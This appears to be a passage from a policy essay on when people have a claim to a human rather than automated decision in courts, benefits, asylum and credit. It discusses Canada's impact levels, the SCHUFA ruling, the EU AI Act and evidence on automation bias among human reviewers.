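Tasioulas was correct in 2023 that no existing tool had passed anything like this test. His remark no longer describes what models can do, although no published study seems to have run the full test on judicial opinions. The closest result comes from Stanford Law School. Professors from 14 American law schools wrote answers to 40 questions that first-year students ask about contracts, then compared them blind with answers from two of Google's AI tools. They preferred the AI's answer 75% of the time, according to a Reuters report reposted in UCLA Faculty Association's *Straws in the Wind* (2026). The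 format matches Volokh's, but explaining contract law to a student is easier than deciding a disputed case. Posner and Saran read all of GPT-5's short opinions and found them clear, accurate and well written, but they did not grade blind and had no panel.

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) offers evidence on the other side. It describes models sitting the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. None wrote a consistent, logically sound judgment based on the right provisions, even with access to precedents that the human candidates didn't have. Some cited statutes that do not exist. The study is a year old, which is a long time in this field, but it suggests that good results in American law may not carry over to a smaller legal system. The best current models seem likely to pass Volokh's test for routine cases in American law, but it is quite uncertain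 whether they would pass elsewhere or in hard appeals.

Passing might not be enough, because an AI judge may be too easily persuaded. According to Scottish Legal News, researchers at Maynooth University and University College Dublin found that the quality of the legal arguments could sway every major model they tested. Judges are supposed to respond to good arguments, so this is partly a virtue. But when two sides have equally strong cases and one has better lawyers, a very easily persuaded judge will favour whoever can pay more. A panel that only grades opinions for persuasiveness might never notice the problem, because an opinion that adopts the better lawyer's argument will read well.

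### When people want the machine

Coglianese expects that, in some areas, people may eventually demand a machine decision instead of a human one. People already choose automation in private life. He mentions eBay's automated system for disputes between buyers and sellers. Its users are more likely to return to the site than customers who never had a dispute. This is suggestive, though people who pursue a dispute may have been keener customers to begin with.

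Speed and cost are more serious grounds. Coglianese points out that some agencies leave people waiting years for a decision, and Volokh expects AI judges to let poor and middle-class people use courts they can't afford now. For people who would otherwise never get a hearing, the choice is between a machine's decision and none. Huq also suggests that people on welfare, who often face stigma, might find dealing with a machine less humiliating, and notes that users of a therapy chatbot found it easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged.

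The claim is strongest where a mistake damages someone's health. Volokh says that if a machine diagnoses illness reliably enough, doctors should use it, whether or not anyone calls it intelligent. Huq gives the example of Flint, Michigan, which in 2018 stopped using a very effective program for locating defective water pipes. Under pressure from residents, the city went back to human judgment, which found defective pipes far less often. A family whose defective pipe stayed in the ground because of this has a real complaint. Hardly any process reason favours human judgment here, because the decision is about the condition of a pipe, and no one owes accountability to a pipe.

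These arguments don't yet establish a right to a machine decision. Huq's premise is that a mistake doesn't wrong anyone if the procedure is good enough, which implies that people have a claim to an adequate procedure, not to the most accurate one available. A right to the best procedure would also be very hard to honour, because an agency would violate it whenever somebody released a slightly better program. People have a more plausible claim to a better procedure when the human one falls below an acceptable standard, for example because it takes four years or depends mostly on which judge the applicant draws. Even then, the agency could meet that claim by hiring and training more people.

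### How many errors a human decision is worth

Explainability, answerability and solidarity can still matter when a machine gets better results but, as Tasioulas accepts, the value of a human decision may not justify the extra mistakes.

Suppose an agency decides 10,000 disability claims. Let *v* be the value to each claimant of having a human decide, apart from any effect on the result, and let *h* be the harm of a wrong refusal. If the human process wrongly refuses *n* more people than the machine would, it is worth having only if *n* is less than 10,000 × *v*/*h*.

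Nobody can measure *v* directly, but a claimant can ask herself how much extra risk of a wrong refusal she would accept to get a human decision. If her answer is one in 200, the break-even point is 50 extra wrong refusals. At one in 1,000 it is 10, and at one in 50 it is 200. With the error rates imagined at the start of this section, the officers wrongly refuse 300 more people than the program, so claimants would have to accept an extra risk of 3% for human decisions to be worthwhile. Some might, but many people who depend on the money surely would not.

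Delay can matter more than errors. Suppose 6,000 of the 10,000 claimants qualify, and human officers take three months longer than the program. Together, those 6,000 wait an extra 1,500 years for their money. If a wrong refusal typically costs someone a year's benefit before the agency corrects it, the delay is equivalent to 1,500 wrong refusals. Waiting is less bad than going without, because the agency eventually pays the arrears. But even if each month of delay is only a tenth as bad as a month's lost benefit, the total is equivalent to 150 wrong refusals, three times the break-even point for a claimant who would accept a risk of one in 200. A government that wants to keep human officers therefore has to employ enough of them to avoid such delays.

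The sum leaves out who is harmed. Fifty people lose a year's income so that 10,000 can have something that matters less to each of them, and the fifty may reasonably say that no number of small gains justifies that. One could answer that everyone faced the same risk beforehand and might have agreed to it, but this is less convincing if the errors fall mostly on people who are bad at filling in forms. It also doesn't help to say that a right should not give way to a calculation, because the fifty had a legal right to the benefit.

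The formula also assumes that a human handles every claim. An agency could instead let the program approve claims and have officers decide only those it would refuse. This arrangement couldn't produce more wrong refusals than the program alone, and might produce fewer. But claimants referred to an officer would wait longer, the agency would need more staff, and some awards would go to people who don't qualify, using money that Huq warns could have gone to someone in need. For many benefits, these drawbacks would still be easier to accept than leaving fifty people without an income.

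For the parking fine, *v* is close to zero and almost any loss of accuracy is too much. For the prison sentence, both *v* and *h* are much larger, and it isn't obvious which grows faster. Errors in sentencing are also hard to count. If one judge would give the convicted man six years and another eight, and both sentences are lawful and sensible, neither judge has made a mistake that a more accurate machine could correct.

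## What gives the three considerations more weight

A machine's accuracy counts for less in sentencing than in a disability claim from someone who plainly meets the criteria. So explainability, answerability and solidarity should probably count for more in some decisions than in others, but Ober and Tasioulas give no formula for this. Tasioulas told Schmidt Sciences that announcing such a right is different from specifying its content. In his chapter on judges, he adds that how acceptable AI is depends on the area of law, the values at stake, the available resources, and the institutional and cultural setting.

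That list is sensible but too general to help an agency choose. Three more specific features of a decision seem to matter most: its complexity, whether it requires balancing values, and how seriously it affects people's rights. Ober and Tasioulas include serious impact in their definition of the right. They mention balancing values in reply to people who want to rid the courts of noise, and touch on complexity only in noting that machine learning systems can rely on more statistical patterns than their designers can follow.

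### Decision complexity

A decision is complex, in the sense used here, if it depends on many interacting particulars that no rule settles in advance. A large amount of data doesn't make a decision complex if rules determine how to treat each item, as they might for a company tax return that lists 50,000 transactions. A four-page disability claim can be complex because the claimant can cook, but not on a day when she has also washed, and can work, but can't predict on which days.

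In *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, Cen and Raghavan (2022) argue that nobody should presume a rule learned from data fits a particular person, however accurate it is on average. They say a decision-maker may make a harmful decision based on the rule only after taking care to rule out that the person is an exception, and the greater the possible harm, the more care this requires.

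They describe four ways exceptions arise, any of which could affect the claimant. Her illness may be rare in the training data. The model may be too simple to capture how her symptoms combine. The agency may have trained it on people unlike those who now apply. Or the data may leave out the fact that matters, such as the two days she spends in bed after cooking.

Their legal precedent comes from American death penalty cases. In the 1970s many states made death the automatic sentence for certain crimes. The Supreme Court rejected this in *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), holding that a court must consider the offender's character and record and the circumstances of the offence before imposing it. In 2012 the Court extended the idea to life sentences without parole for juveniles.

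Cen and Raghavan think that even enough information about each person wouldn't solve the problem, because some uncertainty comes from missing information and some comes from events that nobody can yet know. More detail can even make a prediction less reliable. Suppose a program judges the claimant by looking at similar past claimants. It might find 5,000 with back pain, 40 who also have unpredictable fatigue, and two who also care for a small child. The last group resembles her most, but two people are too few to support a reliable prediction. Cen and Raghavan also give the extreme case of an official deciding at birth whether to confine a child for life because it may one day commit murder. No information available at birth could justify confining the child.

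Complexity affects explainability first. An official can explain a simple decision by citing the rule and the fact that triggered it, but explaining a complex one requires showing how the particulars fit together, which is harder for a machine. Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking* points out that approximate explanations produced after a decision become less reliable as models grow more complex.

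Complexity also affects who can answer for the result. The legislators who passed a rule can defend the outcome of a claim it settles, but if no rule settles the claim, they never decided what should happen to someone in the claimant's position, and only whoever judged the claim can defend a refusal. Complexity adds some weight to solidarity too, since the claimant knows things the form didn't ask about and can help work out her own case. This effect is probably the weakest, because a program can also ask her questions.

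The obvious objection is that machines cope with complexity better than people do. *AI on the path to good decisions* (2026) argues that most objections to AI decisions rest on human-centred assumptions rather than evidence about the quality of the decisions. An officer with ten minutes for each file will use rules of thumb, which also have exceptions. Cen and Raghavan reply that people can take account of a new kind of fact, while most data-driven rules accept only a fixed set of inputs. That was a fair description of scoring programs in 2022, but current language models can read a letter about anything. Both the models and the officer may give an unusual fact the wrong weight.

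One difference remains despite this objection. Officers have different blind spots, so a claimant whom one misjudges may do better with another. If several welfare agencies use the same program, they will all misjudge the same people. Cen and Raghavan warn that the resulting refusals then shape the data for the next program, which learns to repeat them. This is a good reason to want more than one decision-maker, but the second could be a different program.

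Complexity alone is therefore a poor reason to expect a human to decide better, though it is still a reason to want someone who can answer for the decision. The right to be an exception doesn't require a human either, since a program could respect it by giving people the benefit of the doubt whenever its uncertainty was too high for the harm at stake.

### Value balancing

Suppose the convicted man had a weapon and two earlier convictions, but he is sorry for what he did and is the only parent of a young daughter. A judge has to consider what the robbery deserves, public safety, and mercy. These can't be compared in a common unit, so judges who choose different sentences can both defend their choice. Tasioulas (2025), in *To the shoemakers and the ship builders*, says that this plurality of values casts doubt on whether there is any function a machine could optimise to find the right thing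 to do overall.

Tasioulas distinguishes two ways judges can be inconsistent. Decisions that depart from the law clearly violate the rule of law. He finds it harder to assess decisions that apply the law correctly but differ because it leaves a range open, since people disagree about whether it is a moral defect for two men in identical positions to get different sentences within that range. A program that gave everyone seven years would remove the difference, but it wouldn't make seven years the correct sentence.

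When the law allows several results, explanations can justify less of the decision than usual. A judge can give reasons for a sentence somewhere between six and eight years, but those reasons don't determine the exact number. Someone has to choose it, so answerability gains the most weight of the three considerations. If the law allowed only one result, the judge could refer the convicted man to the law, but since it allows several, he can ask her why she chose this one, and an honest answer will include the fact that it was her choice.

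Solidarity also gains weight in sentencing. Ober and Tasioulas argue that a merciful sentence means something different when it comes from a human, because a machine cannot convey a fellow human's response to a hard life. There is also a political reason for a human to decide, since how a community ranks punishment against mercy is partly up to its members, and a judge or jury takes part in that choice as one of them.

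Even when several outcomes are equally defensible, it can matter who or what picks one. A lottery may be fair when two patients have equal claims to one kidney, but it would be a strange way to set a prison term, because a sentence is supposed to express a judgment about what the offender did.

A more serious objection is that a legislature can fix the weights in advance. In kidney allocation, for example, a public body could decide, after open debate, how much to count waiting time, medical urgency and expected benefit, and a program could then rank the patients. People would still have chosen between the values and could answer for that choice, and no doctor could favour a patient they liked. In such a case, value balancing is a reason for people to control the weights, but it gives little reason for a person to decide about each patient.

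Sentencing shows where this approach fails. Cen and Raghavan report that when American states made death sentences automatic, many juries refused to convict murderers at all. Mandatory minimum terms also gave prosecutors more power. The charge now largely determined the sentence, so prosecutors could threaten a heavier charge to obtain a guilty plea. Legislators had meant to remove discretion, but some of it passed from judges in open court to prosecutors, who make their decisions outside it.

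Often no legislature sets the weights, and whoever builds the system chooses them without much discussion. Susienka describes a bank that wants above all to avoid bad loans, so its program turns down some people who would have repaid. The bank has chosen to refuse these customers rather than risk more bad loans, which is a choice between values, although to the customers it may look like a measurement of risk. Publishing the weights would help, and wouldn't require a loan officer to decide each application.

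### Serious impact on rights

A decision has a serious impact on rights if its effect on someone's liberty, livelihood, health, family or legal status is grave or hard to reverse. For example, a wrongful year in prison is serious because no court can give back the time, unlike a mistaken parking fine, which a council can refund.

People who stand to lose more have a greater need for reasons they can check and contest. Cen and Raghavan would also shift the burden of proof, so that anyone who uses a data-driven rule to impose a serious harm must show that the rule suits the person concerned. They use the case of Eric Loomis to show where the burden falls now. A Wisconsin court sentenced him to six years in prison after consulting a risk score. The scoring method was a trade secret, and Loomis argued that this infringed his right to an individualised sentence. The state's Supreme Court rejected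 his argument, partly on the ground that he could have challenged the information about himself. Cen and Raghavan object that this placed an enormous burden on him, and that a program's overall accuracy could not show whether it suited his case.

The other two considerations also seem to matter more when the stakes are higher. Susienka's demand that somebody bear the moral weight of a decision is most pressing when the decision is a life sentence or a refusal to cover life-saving treatment. People also care much more about being recognised as fellow human beings by an official who can lock them up or deport them than by the parking office.

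The law professor Orly Lobel thinks this is backwards. *Automation Rights* (Lobel 2024) starts from the puzzle that lawmakers insist most strongly on human involvement where the stakes are highest, even though a more accurate machine could prevent the most harm there. If officers wrongly refuse more claimants than a program would, requiring officers to decide is worse the more those claimants depend on the benefit.

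She suspects that much of the preference for humans comes from bias. People favour the arrangement they already have, feel losses more strongly than gains, distrust what seems artificial and overrate their own performance. She wants lawmakers to compare machines with people on how well they perform now, how many more people they could serve, how opaque they are, how easily others can trace their failures, how fast they are likely to improve, and how liability works. Where AI does better, she would give people a right to demand it and institutions a duty to use it. In some circumstances she would forbid human intervention.

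Her best example is aviation. Aircraft may fly with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is in control, so the rules bar pilots from flying by hand where a small error could be fatal. She also gives the example of old criminal records, which a government could clear automatically for the many people who qualify but never apply.

Neither example involves much of what Tasioulas wants to protect. An autopilot doesn't judge the passengers, who want to land safely and have no case to argue. Someone whose record a computer clears gets what the law already promised and is unlikely to want to discuss it. Lobel's comparison also leaves out whether anyone can answer to the person affected, since liability mostly concerns who pays. Her examples show that high stakes alone don't create a claim to a human decision, but high stakes may still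 matter when an official is judging someone.

Some of Lobel's evidence is also less clear than she suggests. She says that algorithms such as COMPAS, which predicts reoffending, reduce racial bias overall, but Susienka reports that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black people as high-risk more often and white people as low-risk more often. Lobel also cites a child welfare study in which programs improved caseworkers' work, but that is evidence for using programs to help caseworkers more than for replacing them.

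Even so, the puzzle is a real problem for disability claims. Serious impact raises both the harm of a mistake and the value of a human decision, so it favours a human only if the value grows faster than the harm. That may be true for the convicted man, whose sentence is largely a matter of judgment, but it is much less likely for a claimant who plainly qualifies and can't pay her rent. An agency could address both concerns by keeping its officers and requiring them to check every refusal with a program, which would be a modest version of Lobel's duty to automate.

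### How the factors combine

Suppose someone rates a decision's complexity, value balancing and impact from 0 to 3. Judging a village flower show scores 3 for complexity and 3 for value balancing, because it involves many details and competing ideas of beauty, but 0 for impact, because nobody's rights depend on it. An asylum claim may score 3 for complexity and 3 for impact, but 0 for value balancing, because the law defines who is a refugee. Adding the scores gives both decisions 6, and multiplying them gives both 0. Neither method can be right, because the asylum seeker has the stronger claim to a human decision.

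A better method is to add complexity to value balancing and multiply the sum by impact. The flower show then scores 0 and the asylum claim 9. Checking whether someone is old enough for a state pension also scores 0, even though the person may depend on the money, because only their date of birth matters. Nobody can measure these factors precisely, but the comparison suggests that serious impact makes the other two matter more and has little effect without them.

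Lawmakers usually treat impact as a threshold instead. For example, Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. A threshold is easier to apply, but it treats cases just below it very differently from cases just above it.

A mandatory life sentence is the hardest case for the multiplying approach. Its impact is very serious, but if the statute leaves the judge no choice, it scores 0 for both complexity and value balancing, so the approach gives no reason against letting a program impose it. *Woodson* suggests an answer. The case is simple only because the legislature has told the court to ignore everything else about the defendant, and perhaps no legislature may do that when the harm is grave enough.

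Six public decisions compare roughly as follows.

| Decision | Complexity | Value balancing | Impact on rights | Claim to a human decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking fine | Low: time and payment settle it | Low: the council set the penalty | Low: small and refundable | Very weak |
| Tax assessment | Mostly low: long sums, a few disputed categories | Low: statute sets the rates | Moderate: money, usually repayable | Weak, except on disputed points |
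| Benefit eligibility | High if an illness comes and goes | Low to moderate: fixed criteria, some vague wording | High: basic income | Moderate to strong |
| Organ allocation | Moderate: many factors, mostly measurable | High, but a public body can fix the weights | Very high: possibly fatal | Strong for setting the weights, weaker for each match |
| Asylum | High: scarce and conflicting evidence | Low: the law defines a refugee | Very high: possibly fatal | Strong |
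| Prison sentence | High: the offence and the offender's life both matter | High: punishment, safety and mercy conflict | Very high: years of liberty | Strongest |

Most tax assessments are like the parking fine, but with more arithmetic. The exceptions are disputes about categories, such as whether a courier is an employee or runs her own business. The facts may support either answer, and she may have a lot to say about them.

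Benefit claims vary even more, so an agency that uses the same procedure for all of them will serve some claimants badly. Someone who has lost both legs may meet the criteria on any reading, in which case an officer's judgment would only delay the decision. But someone whose illness comes and goes needs a person to decide what "most days" in the criteria means for someone like her.

Organ allocation scores highly on two factors, but patients also compete for the same organ. If a doctor makes an exception for one patient, another waits longer and may die. This favours a public formula. Deciding whether a patient is well enough to join the waiting list is different because it depends more on the details of the individual case.

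The main difficulty in asylum cases is deciding whether to believe someone who fled without documents. Officials could disagree about how much doubt to tolerate, but the law can set a single standard of proof. Awkwardly, the applicant has a strong claim to a human decision in a system where human judges have differed greatly, as the American figures show.

The case for a human decision is strongest for the prison sentence, because all three factors are high and Lobel's objection is weakest where several outcomes are defensible.

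### Canada's impact levels

Canada's federal government uses an official scale for a similar purpose. Its *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a department to complete and publish an impact assessment before it puts an automated system into use, and then to meet the requirements for the resulting level. The directive also covers systems that only assist an officer who makes the final decision, according to the government's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

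In the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, last updated in May 2026, the department answers 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. A score of up to 25% of the maximum puts a system at Level I (little or no impact), up to 50% at Level II (moderate), up to 75% at Level III (high), and anything above that at Level IV (very high).

When the directive took effect in 2019, systems at Levels I and II could decide without direct human involvement, but a human had to make the final decision at Levels III and IV. The government amended the directive in June 2025, mainly to improve transparency, senior accountability and testing, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. Under the 2026 guidance, the extent of human involvement still rises with the level. The draft amendments in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive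 on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) used the term human "involvement" instead of "intervention" and would have required departments to record each time a person overrode the system.

The scale adds points up, which produces some odd results. Questions about the effects on people are worth at most 52 points, and the question about the type of decision at most 8. A system with the maximum in both areas and no points elsewhere would score 60 out of 169, or about 36%, and be rated Level II. It would need roughly 26 more points, from areas such as the algorithm and the data, to reach Level III. Questions about data are worth up to 55 points, slightly more than those about the effects on people. A system with grave effects will probably score points elsewhere too, but the scale does not guarantee it.

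Good safeguards can also lower the level. A department that earns at least 80% of the available points for consultation and risk reduction gets 15% off its score. With that deduction, a system with 95 points, or 56%, would fall to about 48% and move from Level III to Level II. Under the 2019 rule, this could have removed the requirement for a human to make the final decision, even though a wrongful refusal would do the same harm.

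The tool also tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. Cen and Raghavan would do the opposite, since they count uncertainty as a reason for more caution.

These are partly design faults that the government could correct, for example by assigning Level IV to any system with the most serious effects, whatever the other answers. It would be harder to change the use of one level for a whole system. The person who has lost both legs and the claimant whose illness comes and goes would have the same level of protection, because the system is assessed before either of them applies.

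## When a human in the process counts as the decision-maker

A benefits officer who approves 400 drafts in an eight-hour day has only 72 seconds for each file, but he could still claim to satisfy Canada's 2019 rule that a human make the final decision. If that counts as a human decision, no form of the right gives people much protection. A court could comply with a ban by having a judge sign whatever sentence the program produced, and a claimant who opted out or appealed could get an officer who copied the machine's answer.

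Human involvement is *meaningful* when the person has the authority, information, competence and time to reach a different result. The officer has the authority and perhaps the competence, but not the time.

### Between the machine and the human

An agency could handle the disability claim in roughly four ways. The program could refuse the claim and send the letter. The program could refuse it and an officer could sign the refusal. The program could estimate that the claimant has a 35% chance of meeting the criteria, and an officer could read her file and decide with that score in view. Or an officer could decide without a machine's help. The law tends to recognise only the first and last of these. *When is a decision automated?*, a study of systems used in migration and asylum, argues that legal definitions miss the many systems that assist officials without replacing them.

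An officer who signs without judging the claim cannot answer for the decision. An officer who has weighed the file can explain how far he relied on the score and why, so he is answerable even if it influenced him.

Explainability can fail even when the officer really does decide. If the score led him to refuse a claim he would otherwise have awarded, it is part of the true reason for the refusal. Unless he can find out what the 35% is based on, the claimant won't learn from his letter that her doctor's practice counted against her. A program that decided alone and reported its reasons accurately might give her a better explanation.

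Solidarity depends on whether anyone engages with the claimant, so it can be missing at any point, even when an officer decides alone from a form. Some solidarity can also remain when the decision is automated. If an officer spends an hour helping the claimant describe her illness before the program decides, he has treated her as a partner, though he can't act on what he has learned. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) criticizes discussions of oversight for focusing on the person operating the system, when it also matters whether the person being judged can still understand, question and reshape the decision.

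### When a score is the decision

The EU's Court of Justice ruled on credit scores in the SCHUFA case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). The case was the Court's first chance to interpret Article 22 of the GDPR, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023).

A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and told it to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

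If that was right, nobody had to explain the score to her. SCHUFA hadn't made an automated decision, so it didn't have to explain one, and the lender couldn't explain the calculation because it had never seen it.

The Court read the word "decision" in Article 22 broadly enough to cover the calculation of a score, which SCHUFA carried out by machine. The score also had the significant effect the article requires, because the German court had found that banks refuse a loan "in almost all cases" when the score is too low. So the score was itself an automated decision, and SCHUFA could produce it only under one of Article 22's exceptions. The Court reasoned that firms could otherwise get around the rule by treating the score as mere preparation for the bank's decision.

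A bank employee can therefore be the last person to handle an application without being the only, or even the main, decision-maker in law. The Court did not say how heavily a bank must rely on a score for the score to count as a decision. Refusing 95% of low-scoring applicants is probably enough, but 60% is less clear. The Court was also worried about a gap in legal protection when one company scores applicants and another decides. An agency that scores its own claimants is a different case, but a score that settled their claims would still seem to be a decision.

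How often people agree with a machine doesn't clearly show who decided, because a careful officer would agree with an excellent program nearly every time. Yet Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, notes that some official guidance treats very frequent agreement as a sign that the decision is solely automated. Under that test, an officer might have to overrule a good program occasionally to show that he was paying attention. Researchers sometimes rely on agreement rates too. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, measures automation bias by how often participants agree with the AI. How people respond when the machine is wrong is better evidence of who decided.

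### What regulators ask of a reviewer

In the Global Privacy Assembly's *Resolution on meaningful human oversight of decisions involving AI systems* (September 2025), the world's data protection regulators tried to specify what real human involvement requires. The resolution treats a decision as fully automated unless the human oversight is sufficient and meaningful. It isn't binding, and the US Federal Trade Commission abstained.

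The regulators list six considerations:

- **Agency:** the reviewer can act independently, without fear of repercussions.
- **Clarity of role:** she knows whether she is assessing a decision, accepting or changing a recommendation, or treating the output as one input among many.
- **Knowledge and expertise:** she understands the subject and the system's limits.
- **Resources:** she has enough time, a reasonable workload, relevant information and, where appropriate, access to the person affected.
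- **Timing and effectiveness:** she can step in before the decision does its damage.
- **Evaluation and accountability:** her employer judges her on how diligently she worked and not on the outcome, and remains accountable for the decision itself.

The last of these protects the reviewer from becoming a moral crumple zone. It also means the claimant gets an answer from the agency, not necessarily from the person who judged her case.

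The regulators suggest testing reviewers by slipping in decisions known to be wrong, which avoids the problem with agreement rates. They also suggest that reviewers document their decisions, particularly when they reject the system's output. This could backfire, because an officer who is short of time will then find it easier to agree. Asking for brief reasons either way would remove that incentive, though it would slow everyone down.

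The EU's AI Act makes part of this a legal duty. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires high-risk systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other bodily features, two competent people must normally confirm the match before anyone acts on it, though the law can waive this for police and border work.

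Article 14 requires that a person be able to intervene, not that a person make the decision, so an agency could let its program settle claims while somebody monitored it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* also argues that the Act's focus on AI providers does not adequately address bias caused by design and context. A provider can warn an officer not to trust the program too much, but the agency sets his daily target. Another article requires the agency to choose overseers with suitable competence, training and authority, but it sets no minimum time per case.

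None of this applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the EU's high-risk rules, partly because technical standards and national supervision were running late. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses, including benefits, credit and the courts, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. Systems that public authorities already use generally have until 2 August 2030 to comply, under the transitional rules reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

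### Whether people can do it

Green collected 41 laws and policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions, fourteen stressed human discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human involvement. He concludes that the evidence is against all three approaches.

An institution can escape the restriction on solely automated decisions by having a person sign off on them. Letting that person override the system gives them a larger role, but people often use this discretion badly. Police officers in London judged facial recognition matches to be correct at three times the true rate. Judges in several American jurisdictions made the opposite mistake, often overriding recommendations to release defendants, and they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. On whether human involvement can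 be made meaningful, Green cites studies in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, and in which automation bias persisted after training.

Human overrides can add more errors than they remove, even when officers rarely reverse a correct decision. Suppose a program gets 200 claims in 10,000 wrong. Officers who catch half of these mistakes but reverse 2% of the correct decisions will fix 100 claims and get 196 others wrong, so errors rise from 200 to 296.

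An officer who approves a machine's mistaken refusal because it was on his screen has hardly decided anything, whereas a judge who ignores a machine's sound recommendation out of prejudice has certainly made a decision, though a bad one. Evidence of bad overrides therefore supports Huq's view that people should get the better decision, but it doesn't show that the human was there only for appearances.

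*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose between applicants in 12 pairs, and could earn more by picking people who did well at sums or repaid a loan. Some worked alone, while others had advice from either a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" one that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told them which kind they had.

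The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one, and they followed neither closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Yet this was enough to change who benefited. They favoured women without AI, neither gender with the fair AI, and men with the discriminatory AI. Their own preferences about gender and nationality affected their choices as much with AI as without it. The payments were small and the applicants were strangers on a screen, so the percentages may not carry over to a real bank. But the result suggests that a reviewer can reject much of what a machine recommends and still pass on its bias.

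In the studies covered by *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), the evidence for automation bias was much weaker or absent when experts did something like their normal work. Nine studies found the bias and four did not, but five of the nine used online workers who had no stake or expertise in the tasks. Green himself mentions child welfare staff in Pennsylvania who overrode many of an algorithm's errors. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports a trial in which judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time, and another study in which a subset of judges outperformed the algorithm.

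Expertise doesn't fully protect against automation bias, however. In a study of 27 radiologists reading mammograms, described in the European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), wrong suggestions from an AI significantly reduced accuracy at every level of experience. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the strength of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable. An experienced officer with an hour for each file might well resist it, but that is little evidence that the officer with 72 seconds would.

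### Officials who were present

In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, and the government resigned over it in January 2021. According to Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines*, a program gave benefit applications a risk score, and not having Dutch nationality could raise the score. An official then reviewed the riskiest applications by hand, but got no information about why the program had picked them.

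A human looked at each of these files and could have cleared the parent. But an official who receives a file marked as high risk, with no reason attached, will probably look for something wrong, and many honest files contain a missing signature or a small discrepancy. The authority often demanded the whole benefit back for mistakes like these. Even an official who applied the rules correctly to every file would have produced a discriminatory result, because the score had determined whose files reached him. The program was only part of the problem, because the authority also applied a very harsh reading of the law, which the courts upheld for years.

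Elsewhere, officials knew they could overrule the system but had good reason not to. From 2014 to 2019, a Polish program sorted unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers could change the category, but the EDPS reports that they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and that some local managers discouraged or forbade changes. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were supposed to check the debt notices but had targets that rewarded them for the number they sent out. The EDPS recommends a "presumption of automation by default", under which an institution should treat a system as deciding alone if staff rely heavily on its recommendations.

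### A judge's draft and a second model

Suppose the judge in the robbery case signs a judgment that a language model drafted. Judges already sign drafts by their clerks, and few people think the clerk has therefore decided the case. Whether the judge decided the case depends on what she did before she signed. If she had heard the case, settled on seven years and asked the model to write up her reasons, she decided it. The written reasons may still not explain her decision, because a fluent draft may contain better reasons than the ones she had, and she may adopt them without noticing.

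If the model proposed the seven years and she found the draft convincing, it is harder to say whether she made the decision. She may have thought it through and agreed, or she may have started from seven and looked for reasons to move, and she may not know which. It would help to ask whether she would have objected if the draft had said nine. Courts could make this easier to judge by having judges record a provisional sentence before they see the draft. Green mentions experiments in which asking people to make a preliminary decision beforehand improved how they worked with algorithms.

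Clerks also differ from one another, whereas courts that all used the same model would share its errors.

When a reviewer consults a second model, its agreement with the first may be much weaker evidence than it seems, because the two may make the same mistakes. Suppose an officer who has to review the refusal of the disability claim checks it with a second program. If the first program is wrong in 2% of cases, the second in 5%, and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong in only one case in 1,000. If the second repeats half of the first one's mistakes because both were trained on similar data, both will be wrong in one case in 100.

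Even a very reliable second model doesn't make the officer the decision-maker. If she always follows it when the two disagree, it has decided the claim. But if it points her to page 14 of the doctor's letter, which contradicts the refusal, and she reads the page and changes her mind, the decision is hers because she judged the evidence herself. The distinction is less clear in practice, because a model that selects which pages she sees can influence her without recommending anything, much as the Dutch risk score did.

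### Repairing oversight or replacing it

One response is to give reviewers better conditions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training them on cases where the machine is known to be wrong, and making sure that the time they spend overriding it doesn't hurt their careers. This would probably help, but at twenty minutes a file, the four hundred drafts would occupy nearly seventeen officers for a day, and the agency may have bought the program to avoid paying them. The Global Privacy Assembly accepts that checking every decision is sometimes not feasible, and suggests reviewing samples. Sampling can show that a program works well, but it leaves most claimants without a human decision.

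Green doubts that training can solve the problem, because agencies adopt algorithms for predicting better than people do and then ask the same people to catch the algorithms' mistakes. This is a strong argument if the reviewer's job is to reduce errors. The EDPS takes a similar view of the job, defining oversight as meaningful when it improves the quality of the decisions. But a reviewer who studies a correct refusal and agrees with it can answer for it, even though she hasn't improved the decision. To do that, she must be able to disagree with the program, but she doesn't have to be more accurate than it is.

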